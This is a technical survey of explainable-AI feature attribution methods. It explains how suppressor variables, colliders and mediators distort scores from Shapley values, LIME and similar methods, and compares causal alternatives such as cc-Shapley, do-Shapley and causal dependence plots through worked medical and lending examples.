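*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2022) presents a benchmark for testing which explanation methods highlight suppressors. The benchmark has 100 datasets, each with 1,000 images of 8 by 8 pixels divided into two classes. Each image is a weighted sum of a class-dependent signal, a distractor of random strength, and background noise. The signal occupies the upper left and lower left corners, and the distractor occupies the upper left and upper right. The upper right corner therefore carries no information about the class, but a model can use it to subtract the distractor from the upper left.

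They trained linear classifiers on these images and measured how well each method's scores separated the pixels with signal from the rest. On their scale, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When the signal was strong enough for near-perfect classification, Pattern and its extensions to neural networks came close to 1. Two popular methods stayed at around 0.6:

- LIME approximates the model near one record with a linear model and reports the weights.
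- Permutation importance shuffles one feature's values across records and measures how much the predictions suffer.

The version of SHAP that accounts for correlations between features did moderately well, but permutation importance gave the upper right corner much more importance than the lower left, where the signal appears without the distractor. Errors increased when the signal appeared only in the upper left, where the distractor always overlapped it.

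Pattern succeeded largely because of how the benchmark defines importance. The benchmark counts a pixel as important if it is associated with the class, which is exactly what covariance measures in linear data. The other methods' failures are more informative, but they only show what happens when a user takes a high score as a sign of association. *EXACT* (2024), which proposes a platform for benchmarking explanation methods, reports that the other methods also highlight suppressors in later image tests that include non-linear tasks.

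Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, replaced the images with two features and derived the scores exactly. With the numbering swapped so that X1 is again the suppressor, their data are

X1 = N1 and X2 = Y + N2,

where Y is −1 or 1 with equal probability. The noise terms N1 and N2 have standard deviations s1 and s2 and correlation c. In the best classifier, the weight of the suppressor divided by the weight of the informative feature is −c·s2/s1. If c = 0.8 and s2 is three times s1, the suppressor's weight is 2.4 times as large as the other. Keeping only the features with the highest scores is therefore no protection against suppressors.

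The table below applies the methods they analysed to the running example. The Shapley values are for the record (1, 1).

| Method | What it measures | Age (X1) | Blood pressure (X2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, and LIME in proportion | Change in output per unit of the feature | −1 | 2 |
| Permutation importance | Rise in mean squared error after shuffling | 2 | 8 |
| Marginal Shapley value | Average contribution, marginal rule | −1 | 2 |
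| Conditional Shapley value | Average contribution, conditional rule | −0.25 | 1.25 |
| Pattern | Covariance with the output, divided by its variance | 0 | 0.5 |
| M-plot | Slope of the average output among records with a given value | 0 | 1.5 |
| FIRM | Standard deviation of that average | 0 | 1.5 |
| R² share | Standardised weight times correlation with the target | 0 | 1 |

Counterfactual explanations, which give the smallest change to a record that would alter the decision, also involve the suppressor. For the patient at (1, 1), the closest record with a predicted severity of zero is (1.2, 0.6). A naive reader would take this as advice to lower blood pressure and get older.

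The four methods that give age a score of zero all relate one feature at a time to the output or the target, while the other features vary as they do in the data. The R² share does so only when the analyst computes it from the full model. If the analyst instead trains a separate model on each set of features and uses Shapley's formula to divide the explained variance among the features, age receives 0.125. This is half of the gain from adding age to blood pressure, which raises the explained share from 0.75 to 1.

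### Should a suppressor score zero?

The benchmark and the formulas both rely on a requirement that Haufe and colleagues call the statistical association property. A method has this property if it gives statistically significant non-zero scores only to features that are statistically dependent on the target. It doesn't have to give every such feature a non-zero score, so a method that gave every feature zero would satisfy the property. The property is therefore a minimum requirement and not a full definition of importance.

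The main objection to a score of zero is that it hides the model's use of age. Suppose a hospital moves the model to a clinic where medication keeps blood pressure from rising with age, so that X2 = 0.5·Y. The output is then Y − X1, and the model, which previously made no error, is now wrong by the patient's standardised age. A reader could foresee this risk from the weight of −1, but might conclude from a score of zero that the model would be unaffected. A developer who deleted age because of its zero score would also lose a quarter of the explained variance.

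Haufe and colleagues reply that a model may use a feature only to make its output independent of that feature. If a hiring model puts weight on a protected attribute such as sex, it may be exploiting information in that attribute or removing the attribute's influence from another feature, and the weight alone does not show which.

Wilming and colleagues also reply that readers can misinterpret a suppressor's score. They describe a disease marker whose normal level differs between the sexes, although the disease is equally common in both. A good model therefore corrects for sex. A clinician who sees a high score for sex may wrongly conclude that it affects the risk of disease, and one who knows it doesn't may wrongly conclude that the model is untrustworthy. They add that suppressors and informative features are correlated, so people cannot change one independently of the other in the real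 world. Tests that alter one input at a time therefore reveal little about how the model behaves in normal use.

This last argument has the same weakness as the case for the conditional rule. Inputs in deployment do not always follow the distribution of the training data, and debugging often concerns the inputs that don't. Wilming and colleagues themselves accept that a feature's influence on the output can be useful for debugging. Haufe and colleagues, by contrast, call the statistical association property necessary for all the purposes they discuss, including model diagnosis. But they also mention a developer who wants to find every feature the model uses in order to remove the rest. A score of zero for a suppressor would be wrong for that developer, because the model uses the suppressor.

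Each side is right for some purposes. A scientist looking for correlates of a disease, or a doctor comparing an explanation with medical knowledge, should want age to score zero. An engineer who needs to know how a faulty age entry would affect the prediction should want the weight. An auditor needs more than either number, because in the disease-marker example the model's outputs may be unrelated to sex overall even though a man and a woman with the same marker level receive different predictions. Whether that is unfair depends on the standard the auditor applies.

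Reporting both a feature's weight and its covariance with the target would avoid much of the confusion. A large weight with zero covariance shows that the feature matters only in combination with others. It does not prove that the feature is a suppressor, because the same numbers arise when age has a direct protective effect on the disease and an equally large harmful effect through blood pressure. The statistical association property would still require a score of zero, even though age affects the disease. Wilming and colleagues acknowledge that such cancellations are possible but consider them "rather irrelevant in practice", so in effect they assume faithfulness.

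### Refitting one feature at a time

Two papers from 2025 extend Pattern to nonlinear models. In *Correcting Misinterpretations of Additive Models*, Clark, Wilming and colleagues study generalised additive models, which add up a separate curve for each feature. Many people consider these models easy to interpret because they can look at the curves one by one. Clark and colleagues show that the curves can mislead in the same way as linear weights. A suppressor gets a curve that isn't flat, because the model uses it to correct another feature. Their method, PatternGAM, relates each feature to the prediction separately.

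Gjølbye and colleagues explain single records with a method called PatternLocal. It starts from a linear approximation of the model near the record, such as the one LIME produces. It then computes the approximation's output for real records nearby and applies the Pattern formula to these records and outputs, giving closer records more weight. They use this output instead of the true label because scores based on the label would explain the task and not the model.

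In their main example, a version of the XOR function with an added suppressor, LIME, Kernel SHAP and the model's slope all gave the suppressor substantial scores, while PatternLocal reduced its score to almost zero. However, their proof that the score is exactly zero uses the covariances of the whole dataset, which a narrow neighbourhood does not preserve. In the running example, weighting nearby records by a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 gives age a score of −0.11 and blood pressure 0.44. As the neighbourhood shrinks, the ratio of the two scores approaches that of the model's own weights, −1 to 2, so age, the suppressor, again gets a substantial share of the credit. A more local explanation therefore gives an analyst less protection from suppressors.

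Gjølbye and colleagues also tested PatternLocal on 64-by-64-pixel images, each containing shapes made of four blocks on a noisy background. In some tests they smoothed the noise, which turned background pixels near the shapes into suppressors. PatternLocal beat the other explanation methods on both non-linear tasks. But when the shapes moved and rotated against smoothed noise, two simple edge-detection filters did as well or better. These filters don't use the model, so a good score on this task is weak evidence that a method explains the model. The filters lost their advantage on brain scans with artificial lesions, which lack sharp edges.

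The experiments tuned each method's settings by comparing its scores with the correct answer on a validation set, which a user with real data doesn't have. PatternLocal also needs enough training records near the one it explains, and it assumes that a given position in the image means roughly the same thing across images, which is often true of medical scans but not of holiday photos.

Every method that scores features one at a time is limited because, as Martin and Haufe point out, combinations of features can carry information that no single feature does. Their breakfast example (G = 85 + 0.4·C + 40·Y + U) illustrates this.

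In the simulation, 15% of patients have diabetes (Y = 1), the carbohydrate intake C has mean 60 and standard deviation 25, and the noise U has mean 0 and standard deviation 10. The average reading is therefore 109 for healthy patients and 149 for diabetics.

A reading of 129 lies exactly halfway between these averages and leaves the probability of diabetes at 15%. Knowing only what the patient ate for breakfast also leaves it at 15%. Both features therefore have a single-feature score of zero for this patient, even though together they decide the diagnosis. With a reading of 129, the probability of diabetes is 99.8% if the patient ate 10 units of carbohydrate and less than 0.01% if the patient ate 110 units.

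### Observing the feature and intervening on its context

Shapley values take combinations of features into account, but they again give the suppressor, breakfast, a nonzero score. Breakfast's score is the average of what it adds alone, which is zero, and what it adds once the glucose reading is known. For the patient who ate little, that is ½·(0.998 − 0.15) = +0.424. For the patient who ate a lot, it is ½·(0 − 0.15) = −0.075, so large breakfasts get negative scores.

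Martin and Haufe trace the error to the way in which Shapley values treat the context, meaning the features already revealed when the method adds a new one. Their alternative, cc-Shapley (short for "causal context"), keeps the same weights but intervenes on the context instead of observing it:

φcc(j) = Σ [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · ( E[Y | Xj, do(S)] − E[Y | do(S)] )

Suppose the context is a glucose level of 129. Glucose is a collider because breakfast and diabetes both affect it, so observing the level links the two. If somebody instead sets the level to 129, for instance with an infusion, neither breakfast nor diabetes explains it, and knowing what the patient ate provides no information about the disease. Setting the level removes the arrows into glucose in the causal graph, so glucose is no longer a collider. Setting any set of context features has the same effect.

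Breakfast has no effect on diabetes in this example, and no cause in common with it, so its score is zero in both contexts. When glucose is the feature and breakfast the context, intervening and observing give the same result, because nothing in the graph causes breakfast. Glucose therefore keeps the benefit of the correction for breakfast:

| Patient with G = 129 | Probability of diabetes | Shapley, C | Shapley, G | cc-Shapley, C | cc-Shapley, G |
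|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C = 10 | 99.8% | +0.424 | +0.424 | 0 | +0.424 |
| C = 110 | under 0.01% | −0.075 | −0.075 | 0 | −0.075 |

Ordinary Shapley values add up to the difference between the patient's probability and the average, which is 0.848 for the first patient in the table. The cc-Shapley values add up to only half of that, so a score of 0.424 cannot be read as a feature's share of the difference. Martin and Haufe acknowledge that their scores do not add up in this way in general, and argue that treating the feature and its context differently is what removes the false associations.

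The method intervenes only on the context and observes the feature it is scoring. This matters whenever the target causes the feature, as when diabetes raises glucose. Briefly changing a patient's glucose would neither cause nor cure diabetes, so a score based on intervening on glucose would be zero, even though glucose is the best evidence available. According to Martin and Haufe, causal Shapley values, which also intervene on the feature but use the model's output instead of Y, still give breakfast a negative score.

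Unlike methods that use only the records, cc-Shapley can distinguish the two explanations of how age and blood pressure are related to the disease. If age is only noise, setting blood pressure from outside leaves age unrelated to the disease, and age scores zero. If age has a direct protective effect, that effect remains, and the score is −x1/2. The scores differ only because the analyst supplies a different causal graph in each case.

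### Evidence for cc-Shapley

Martin and Haufe first tested the idea on 3,000 randomly generated linear causal models, each with eight features and a target. For each model, they estimated the coefficient of one feature, X1, in three ways: on its own, with X2 as an observed context, and with X2 as a context set by intervention. When X2 was almost purely a collider between X1 and the target, observing it usually moved the coefficient far from the value estimated from X1 alone, while intervening on it left the coefficient unchanged.

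The theory predicts this result if the graph is correct. DirectLiNGAM, an algorithm that can determine the direction of arrows in linear systems when the noise is not normally distributed, recovered the graph from the data. The simulated systems were linear and had non-normal noise, so the test shows that the whole procedure can work without prior causal knowledge when the data suit the algorithm.

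In a second simulation, diabetes depended on body mass index (BMI), with a risk of about 12% at a BMI of 25 and 27% at 35. BMI and diabetes both raised the patient's average blood sugar and influenced the glucose reading. Ordinary Shapley values gave high BMI a negative score, as if it protected against diabetes, while cc-Shapley gave it a positive one. Since neither blood measurement causes BMI or diabetes in this simulation, the cc-Shapley value of BMI equals its single-feature score.

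BMI's negative score is misleading about the causes of diabetes, but it reflects a real influence on prediction. If two patients have the same blood measurements and one is much heavier, the heavier patient's weight accounts for part of those measurements, so diabetes is a less likely explanation. A good model may well lower its estimate for that patient. A doctor who wants to understand the estimate needs to know about this negative influence, but cc-Shapley removes it from BMI's score.

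The only test on real measurements used protein concentrations in cells, from a 2005 study by Sachs and colleagues with a known causal graph. The task was to predict the level of one protein, PKA, from seven others. Taken alone, PKC had a slightly positive relation to PKA. Its ordinary Shapley values were mixed or negative, while its cc-Shapley values remained slightly positive. PKC is connected to PKA through several colliders, so collider bias plausibly explains the change of sign. However, nobody knows the correct scores for these data, and agreement with the single-feature relation doesn't prove that a score is right. Martin and Haufe also computed both kinds of score on samples drawn from a causal model they had fitted to the data, so any error in the graph would affect the results.

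The method's dependence on the causal graph is the main obstacle to wider use. The method assumes that the graph is correct and that no hidden common causes lie outside it, which Martin and Haufe call "typically an oversimplification". It also takes a lot of computation, because it fits two models for each combination of a feature and a context. Eight features give 1,024 such combinations, and twenty give more than ten million. Faster approximations exist for ordinary Shapley values, but the paper includes no attempt to adapt them. The method cannot yet be used on images, because a causal graph needs variables with a fixed meaning, which pixels lack.

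In its standard form, cc-Shapley also scores features by their relation to the target, not to a particular model's output. Two models that predict diabetes from the same records would receive the same scores, even if one corrected for breakfast and the other ignored it. Martin and Haufe suggest that an analyst could use the model's output as an estimate of the target, which should give similar results if the model is accurate. This is least helpful for faulty models, which are often the ones people want to explain.

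## How credit is divided between a feature and its mediators

When one feature acts through another, an analyst has to choose how to divide credit for the effect between them. If age raises blood pressure and blood pressure causes a disease, the analyst can credit the disease to age, to blood pressure, or partly to each. The same choice arises in ordinary regression, where the division of credit depends on which variables the analyst includes.

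### Coefficients that answer different questions

In the version of the running example where blood pressure (X2) causes the disease and the direct and indirect effects of age (X1) cancel, a regression of the disease on age alone gives age a coefficient of 0, its total effect. Adding blood pressure to the regression changes age's coefficient to −1, its direct effect, because the regression now compares people of different ages with the same blood pressure.

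In the larger regression, blood pressure has a coefficient of 2. This is its total effect, since no other feature lies between blood pressure and the disease, and including age removes the confounding. The table of results therefore lists age's direct effect next to blood pressure's total effect without distinguishing them. Treating the two as the same kind of effect is the "Table 2 fallacy", which the epidemiologists Daniel Westreich and Sander Greenland named in 2013 after the table where medical papers usually report such coefficients. No single regression gives both total effects here. Estimating the total effect of age requires leaving blood pressure out, but leaving age out changes the coefficient of blood pressure from 2 to 1.5.

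*PWSHAP* (Ter-Minassian, Clivio and colleagues, 2023) warns that reading Shapley values as causal effects makes the same mistake. This is easiest to see with marginal Shapley values, which follow directly from the coefficients in a linear model.

The problem is worse when the mediator is missing from the data. In the 1990s, researchers trained several models on hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. One model learned to predict a lower risk for patients with asthma. Rich Caruana and colleagues, who described the case in 2015, explained that hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care. This care, which was not among the model's features, helped them so much that they died less often than other patients.

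Suppose, using invented figures, that under ordinary care 10% of pneumonia patients without asthma die and 20% of those with asthma die, and that intensive care reduces both risks by three quarters. If everyone with asthma gets intensive care and nobody else does, the records show death rates of 5% with asthma and 10% without. The model is right about these records, and the total effect of asthma, given how hospitals respond to it, is −5 percentage points. But if a hospital relies on the prediction to send asthma patients home, they lose the intensive care and 20% of them die.

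Attribution methods cannot fix this, because they divide credit only among the features the model has. Adding care as a feature would help only if some asthma patients had received ordinary care. In the invented figures none did, so the records contain no information about how asthma patients fare under ordinary care.

### Causal Shapley values

Suppose, then, that the mediators are among the features. Tom Heskes and colleagues, in *Causal Shapley Values*, keep the usual Shapley formula but fill in the missing features from their distribution after an intervention:

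v(S) = E[ f(X) | do(X_S = x_S) ]

This intervention changes a feature in the world, whereas the one that led Janzing and colleagues to the marginal rule changes the model's inputs. If age affects blood pressure, setting a patient's age changes the distribution of blood pressure, but setting blood pressure does not change age.

Let R be the features still missing once feature i has joined the set S. Adding and subtracting one intermediate term splits the contribution of i, v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S), in two:

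- Direct: E[ f(x_S, x_i, X_R) | do(x_S) ] − E[ f(x_S, X_i, X_R) | do(x_S) ]
- Indirect: E[ f(x_S, x_i, X_R) | do(x_S, x_i) ] − E[ f(x_S, x_i, X_R) | do(x_S) ]

The direct part of a feature's contribution is the change in the model's expected output when the value x_i is entered and the distribution of the missing features stays fixed. The indirect part is the further change when that distribution shifts in response to x_i. Averaging each part over all orders of the features divides the feature's whole score into a direct and an indirect part. Marginal values have no indirect part, because the marginal rule always keeps the distribution of the missing features fixed.

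Heskes and colleagues compare four causal explanations for the same correlation between two features, X1 and X2. X1 may cause X2, as the season affects the temperature; X2 may cause X1; a hidden variable may cause both; or each may affect the other, as obesity and sleep apnoea do. The data on the two features look identical in all four cases.

We can apply this to the running example, f = 2·X2 − X1, for the patient at (1, 1). If age causes blood pressure, setting age to 1 raises the expected blood pressure to 0.5, so v(X1) = −1 + 2·0.5 = 0. Setting blood pressure to 1 leaves the expected age at 0, so v(X2) = 2. With both features set, the output is 1. The score for age is ½·[(0 − 0) + (1 − 2)] = −0.5. The other rows of the table are calculated the same way.

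| Source of the correlation | Age, direct part | Age, indirect part | Age, score | Blood pressure, score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age causes blood pressure | −1 | +0.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| Blood pressure causes age | −0.75 | 0 | −0.75 | 1.75 |
| A hidden variable causes both | −1 | 0 | −1 | 2 |
| Each affects the other | −0.75 | +0.5 | −0.25 | 1.25 |

Blood pressure cannot cause age, but the second row would apply to other features with the same numbers. In that row, age's direct part is smaller in magnitude than its coefficient of −1 because the expected age is already 0.5 once blood pressure is 1, and revealing the true age moves it by only another 0.5.

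The hidden-variable row gives the marginal scores, and the last row gives the conditional scores. Anyone who reads either kind of score as the effect of changing a real feature is therefore assuming the causal structure in that row, usually without saying so.

The causal rule fixes part of the problem with the conditional rule. In the model f = βX2, it gives X1 zero credit if X2 causes X1 or if a hidden variable causes both. But if X1 causes X2, X1 still gets credit for only half of its effect through X2.

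The same halving appears in the first row of the table. *Causal Shapley Values* presents its scores as estimates of a feature's total effect, but in that row age has a total effect of 0 on the output and a score of −0.5. The score averages two experiments. In one, blood pressure responds to age and the output stays the same. In the other, blood pressure is already held fixed, and the output falls by 1.

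### Which orders should count

Christopher Frye, Colin Rowat and Ilya Feige proposed asymmetric Shapley values in 2019. These avoid the halving by averaging only over orders in which causes come before their effects. If age causes blood pressure, only one order remains. Age gets v(X1) − v(∅) = 0, which is its total effect, and blood pressure gets 1 − 0 = 1. That 1 is the coefficient, 2, multiplied by 0.5, the amount by which the patient's blood pressure exceeds the value expected at that age.

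Dropping orders also saves computation. In *Asymmetric and causal Shapley value explanations*, a guide to the shapr package, Olsen arranges seven features in three successive groups of one, two and four. Only 20 of the 128 possible sets of features respect that arrangement.

The original version of asymmetric values combines the restricted orders with the conditional rule. This works in a simple chain, where conditioning on a cause and intervening on it give the same result. It fails when a hidden variable causes both features. Neither feature then causes the other, so both orders count, and X1 gets credit in the model f = βX2 although changing X1 would not change the output.

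Heskes and colleagues show the practical difference with a model that predicts daily bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C. They compared two days in 2012, one in October and one in December, when the temperature was about 13 °C, which was low for October but high for December. The model predicted 6,117 rentals for the October day and 6,241 for the December day. Marginal values gave nearly the same explanation for both predictions, with almost all the credit going to temperature. Asymmetric values gave most of the credit to the season. Symmetric causal values, which use all the orders, credited both temperature and season.

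Nobody knows the correct scores for these two days, so the comparison illustrates the methods but does not test them. The paper cites psychological theories that people judge causes by imagining several scenarios, which resembles averaging over all orders, but also theories that people mainly credit the root cause in a sequence of events. It recommends user studies to find out which explanations serve people better.

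Asymmetric values also have a technical weakness, which is that they can change when an analyst adds a causal arrow that has no effect. For example, a model might output 1 when exactly one of two yes-or-no features, X1 and X2, is present, and 0 otherwise. If the features are independent and each is present half the time, the average output is 0.5, and knowing either feature alone leaves it there. Each feature therefore scores 0.25 for a record with output 1. If the analyst then adds an arrow from X1 to X2 with a strength of exactly zero, the model and the relationship between the features stay the same. But X1 now has to come first, so the asymmetric scores become 0 for X1 and 0.5 for X2. Symmetric causal values stay at 0.25 each, which gives an analyst who is unsure whether a weak arrow exists good reason to prefer them.

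Causal Shapley values can be computed without the complete causal graph of the features, which few people know. The analyst sorts the features into groups, puts the groups in causal order, and states whether the remaining correlations within each group come from a hidden common cause or from mutual influence. For the bicycle model, the long-term trend came first, then the season, then four weather measurements. Heskes and colleagues assumed mutual influence among the weather measurements because they had no better account of how these affect each other. They also assumed the features were jointly normal, a restriction Olsen has since removed in shapr.

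### From the model's output to the real outcome

Causal Shapley values explain the output of a model that the analyst can run. Nobody can rerun a customer's decision to renew a subscription with different features. For such cases, Jung, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2022), in *On Measuring Causal Contributions via do-interventions*, replace the model's output with the real outcome:

v(S) = E[ Y | do(X_S = x_S) ]

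The resulting scores are called do-Shapley values. If Y is the output of a model, do-Shapley values are the same as causal Shapley values.

The change matters for the two stories about age and blood pressure. Age raises blood pressure in both, so the causal Shapley values of the model's output are −0.5 and 1.5 in both. If blood pressure causes the disease, the do-Shapley values are the same two numbers. If blood pressure is only a symptom, changing either feature leaves the disease as it was, and both features score 0. (Jung and colleagues assume that the outcome comes last in the causal order, which rules out the symptom story, but one can still apply the formula to it.)

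An analyst who has only records must express v(S) without any intervention. When there are no hidden common causes, this is possible for every set S:

E[ Y | do(x_S) ] = Σ E[ Y | x ] · Π P( x_j | features before j )

The sum runs over the possible values of the features outside S, and the product has one factor for each of those features. The features in S have no factor because the intervention overrides their usual causes. Everything on the right-hand side can be computed from the records.

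Observational data can be enough even when some variables share hidden causes. Jung and colleagues prove that they are enough if no variable shares a hidden cause with one of its direct effects, or is linked to one by a chain of variables in which each neighbouring pair shares a hidden cause. The condition fails if, for example, weight raises blood pressure and an unrecorded diet affects both, because the data then mix the effect of weight with that of diet. A computer can check the condition quickly even for many features, whereas checking every set S separately would take exponentially long. A graph that fails the condition may still allow the calculation.

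Jung and colleagues simulated an outcome equal to 3·V1 + 0.4·V2 + V3 plus noise, and compared estimated rankings of the three features with the ranking by true do-Shapley values. Rank correlation runs from −1 (reverse order) to 1 (perfect agreement). On three causal graphs, rankings from their best estimator had correlations of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.93, while those from conditional Shapley values had correlations of −0.28, −0.74 and 0.52. The comparison favours their estimator, because the reference ranking is defined by do-Shapley values and the estimator was given the correct graph. Still, the negative correlations show that conditional scores can nearly reverse the order of the causes even with only three features.

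Jung and colleagues' method requires a separate formula, with its own fitted models, for each set of features. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025) proposes fitting one causal model to all the data and using it to simulate every intervention. The analyst must still check that the observational data determine the answer, because a fitted causal model will return a number even when they don't.

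### Separate answers for separate paths

A single score for a feature combines the feature's direct effect on the prediction with its effects through other features, and a reader may need to separate them. Ter-Minassian and colleagues discuss a college-admission model whose features are sex, exam results and department. Sex may affect the prediction directly, which would reflect prejudice, or through the choice of department, since some departments are more competitive. They regard only the direct path as unfair.

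Their method, PWSHAP, examines one yes-or-no feature T, such as sex or a medical treatment. For a set S of other features, it computes

Ψ(S) = v(S ∪ {T}) with T = 1, minus v(S ∪ {T}) with T = 0,

using the conditional rule. Comparing Ψ for suitable sets then isolates the paths. Suppose that one department admits 60% of applicants and another 20%, regardless of sex, and that three-quarters of the men but only a quarter of the women apply to the first. With the department in S, Ψ is zero. With S empty, the average prediction is 50% for men and 30% for women. The whole gap of 20 points therefore runs through the department.

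The arithmetic would be the same if T were a medical treatment and the department were a hospital ward that influences who gets it. The 20 points would then be confounding, not an effect of the treatment. PWSHAP relies on the user's causal graph to tell these cases apart. It also assumes that T is a cause of the outcome and that the graph agrees with the independences in the data.

Loftus, Bynum and Hansen (2023), in *Causal Dependence Plots*, draw a curve instead of calculating a score. They start from the partial dependence plot, which sets one feature to a chosen value in every record, leaves the other features unchanged, averages the model's outputs, and repeats this for a range of values. They prove that this plot shows the natural direct effect. To plot the total effect, they use a causal model of the features to work out how each record's other features would respond, then feed the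 adjusted records to the predictive model. Other versions of the plot show the indirect effect, or the effect with chosen features held at fixed values.

In their example, parental income P ranges from 0 to 1.5, school funding is F = 2P³ + noise, and a graduate's salary is S = F − P² + noise. For a model that has learned the salary equation exactly, the direct curve follows −P² and falls throughout. The total curve follows 2P³ − P², which dips slightly until P = 1/3 and then climbs, ending 4.5 above its starting point. Someone who saw only the partial dependence plot would conclude that the model predicts lower salaries for children of richer parents.

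Trained models can differ from the equation. In the same example, the direct curve for a random forest, which averages many decision trees, rose with income. Income and funding are so closely related here that the forest may have used one in place of the other. A causal dependence plot shows how the model's predictions respond to changes in the world, so anyone who reads it as a description of the world itself will repeat any errors the model makes.

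### Influence through proxies

All of these methods require some causal knowledge about the features, but the method in *Auditing Black-box Models for Indirect Influence* (Adler, Falk and colleagues, 2016) does not. Its motivating example is redlining, in which lenders excluded race from their decisions but used postcodes closely tied to race. A test that alters only the entry for race would show no influence. Deleting the postcode as well would discard any other information it carries about a loan.

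Their solution is to alter the other features just enough that nobody can predict race from them. Suppose that incomes in two groups have the same spread around averages of 40,000 and 60,000. The method shifts both distributions to an average of 50,000 and keeps each person's rank within the group. Someone with 45,000 in the poorer group and someone with 65,000 in the richer group both end up at 55,000. Income then carries no information about the group but still separates high earners from low earners within it. The auditor treats every other feature in this way, runs the original model on the altered records, and computes

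influence = accuracy on the original records − accuracy on the altered records.

Adler and colleagues tested this on 6,000 artificial items in two classes. Feature A was the item's row number, B was twice that number, and C was its negative. A decision tree trained on these data used only A, so an earlier auditing method, based on random shuffling, assigned no influence to B and C. With the new method, removing any one of the three features cut the tree's accuracy from 100% to between 50% and 53%, about the same as guessing.

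Census data provided a more realistic check, because they record education twice, as a category and as a number. Removing either version changed the same share of a decision tree's predictions, about 35%. With the shuffling method, the shares were only 2% and 8%, because the tree could still use the other version.

The method alters one feature at a time, so information about race may remain in combinations of features. It also measures shared information, not causal influence. In the running example, removing age from blood pressure leaves only e, the part unrelated to age. If the auditor also replaces age with its average of 0, the model outputs 2e as before, so the audit finds that age has no influence. This matches the total effect if age causes blood pressure. But if a hidden variable causes both, changing age does change the output, and the audit does not detect this. An auditor looking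 for proxies may accept this, since the model's outputs are unrelated to age in either case.

### Holding mediators at their actual values

The methods so far compare a record with an average, or a model's accuracy before and after a change. Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026), in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, argue that these are the wrong comparisons for someone who wants to know why a particular decision went against them. In their example, a bank checks the credit scores of male applicants only and rejects everyone else outright. Alice, who has bad credit, applies for a loan and the bank refuses her. It never looked at her credit, so it seems clear that her sex was the reason.

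Changing one fact at a time doesn't show that Alice's gender and bad credit both count against her. If she were a man, the bank would check her credit and refuse her, and if she had good credit, it would still refuse her because she is a woman. Shapley values divide the blame equally between the two features. If the features are independent and each has two equally likely values, the average chance of a loan is ¼, and knowing either Alice's gender or her credit lowers it to 0. Each feature therefore scores ½·[(0 − ¼) + (0 − 0)] = −⅛.

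Sex and credit are independent in this example, so SHAP's reliance on correlation does not explain the equal split, although Urbaniak and colleagues attribute it to that. The difficulty arises because the bank lends exactly when an applicant is male and has good credit, and this rule is symmetric in the two features. A second bank could check credit first and ask about sex only if the credit is good. It would make the same decisions, but its reason for refusing Alice would be her credit. A method that uses only the two features and the decision cannot distinguish the two banks, so explaining the refusal requires a record of the steps that led to it.

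Philosophers and computer scientists who study "actual causality" use such a record by holding some intermediate facts at their actual values. Alice never failed a credit check. If we keep that fact and change her sex, she gets the loan, whereas changing her credit makes no difference whatever we hold fixed. The usual definition requires a search through all the combinations of facts one might hold fixed, and its verdict is only yes or no. Urbaniak and colleagues replace the search with random sampling. Each draw has three steps:

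1. Choose some candidate causes and some intermediate facts to hold at their actual values.
2. Change the candidate causes to other values and see whether the outcome changes.
3. Set the candidate causes to their actual values and see whether the outcome stays the same.

A feature's score, called its probabilistic causal impact, reflects how often draws that include the feature pass both tests. For numerical outcomes, the method uses the size of the change instead.

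A test of the score used a less predictable version of the bank, which checks 20% of women and 90% of men and occasionally overrides the result of a check. When nothing was held fixed, Alice's credit scored 0.240 and her sex 0.210. When half of the draws held the result of the credit check fixed, her sex scored 0.263 and her credit 0.199. For Bob, a man with bad credit whom the bank also refused, credit still scored well above sex, at 0.119 to 0.019.

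The analyst chooses how often to hold the credit check fixed, and this choice can change the ranking. Since the score is an average over draws, the published figures imply that Alice's sex scores higher than her credit once about 16% of the draws hold the check fixed. The ranking is fairly robust to this choice, but it depends on the analyst recognising that the check is worth holding fixed.

Their other example is a chain, X → M → Y. They require that a method give an effect no credit when explaining its cause, and find that causal Shapley values still credit M when explaining X. This objection confuses explaining a model's output with explaining the real value of X. Causal Shapley values explain the model's output, and a model that predicts X from M does use M, just as a doctor infers a disease from a symptom. For the real value of X, the do-Shapley value of M is zero, because changing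 M does not change X.

They also require the direct cause M to outrank the indirect cause X when Y is the outcome. Causal Shapley values don't guarantee this. If the output is βM and M equals its expected value given X, the two share the credit equally. With the new score, M led X by 0.034 when nothing was held fixed and by 0.133 when mediators were held at their actual values. It is debatable whether M should lead, given the theory that people mainly credit the root cause. Asymmetric values follow that theory and would give X all the credit in the βM example.

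Sampling makes the score practical for larger systems. In a benchmark with a one-hour limit, exact search could handle only about 17 variables, while sampling still found the correct cause more than 85% of the time with about 60. Sampling can miss a cause that shows up only when the analyst holds a rare combination of facts fixed. A larger drawback is that the method needs a complete causal model, including the random variation in every step, to simulate what would have happened to this applicant.

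*Causal Explanations through Counterfactual Variable Attributions* (Lee, Plecko and Bareinboim, 2025) also explains individual outcomes, and emphasizes that data almost never determine such a model. Its counterfactual Shapley values measure how a person's outcome would have differed if some of their features had been those of another, randomly chosen person, with everything else unchanged. When the data don't determine these values, the method can give bounds instead of a single number. Applied only to sex and credit at the original bank, the score would again split the blame equally, since it would not hold the credit check fixed.

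### What each method needs to know

| Method | Data or access | Causal knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal Shapley values | Model and records | None |
| Conditional Shapley values | Model and joint distribution of the features | None |
| Asymmetric Shapley values | Model and joint distribution of the features | Causal order of the features or groups |
| Causal Shapley values | Model and joint distribution of the features | Causal order, and the source of the correlations within each group |
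| do-Shapley values | Records of features and outcome | Causal graph, including where hidden common causes may lie |
| PWSHAP | Model and joint distribution of the features | Causal graph around one yes-or-no feature |
| Causal dependence plots | Model and records | Equations that link the features to each other |
| Adler and colleagues' audit | Model and records | None |
| Probabilistic causal impact | Causal model that can simulate individual cases | Complete, including intermediate steps and random variation |

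"None" means that a method runs without causal knowledge, but interpreting its scores causally still requires that knowledge. An analyst who is unsure of the graph can compute the scores under several graphs and report the range. Loftus and colleagues do this for the salary example by adding a rival causal model in which parental income does not affect school funding. Under that model, the total curve is the same as the direct curve, so their plot shows a band between falling and rising predictions.

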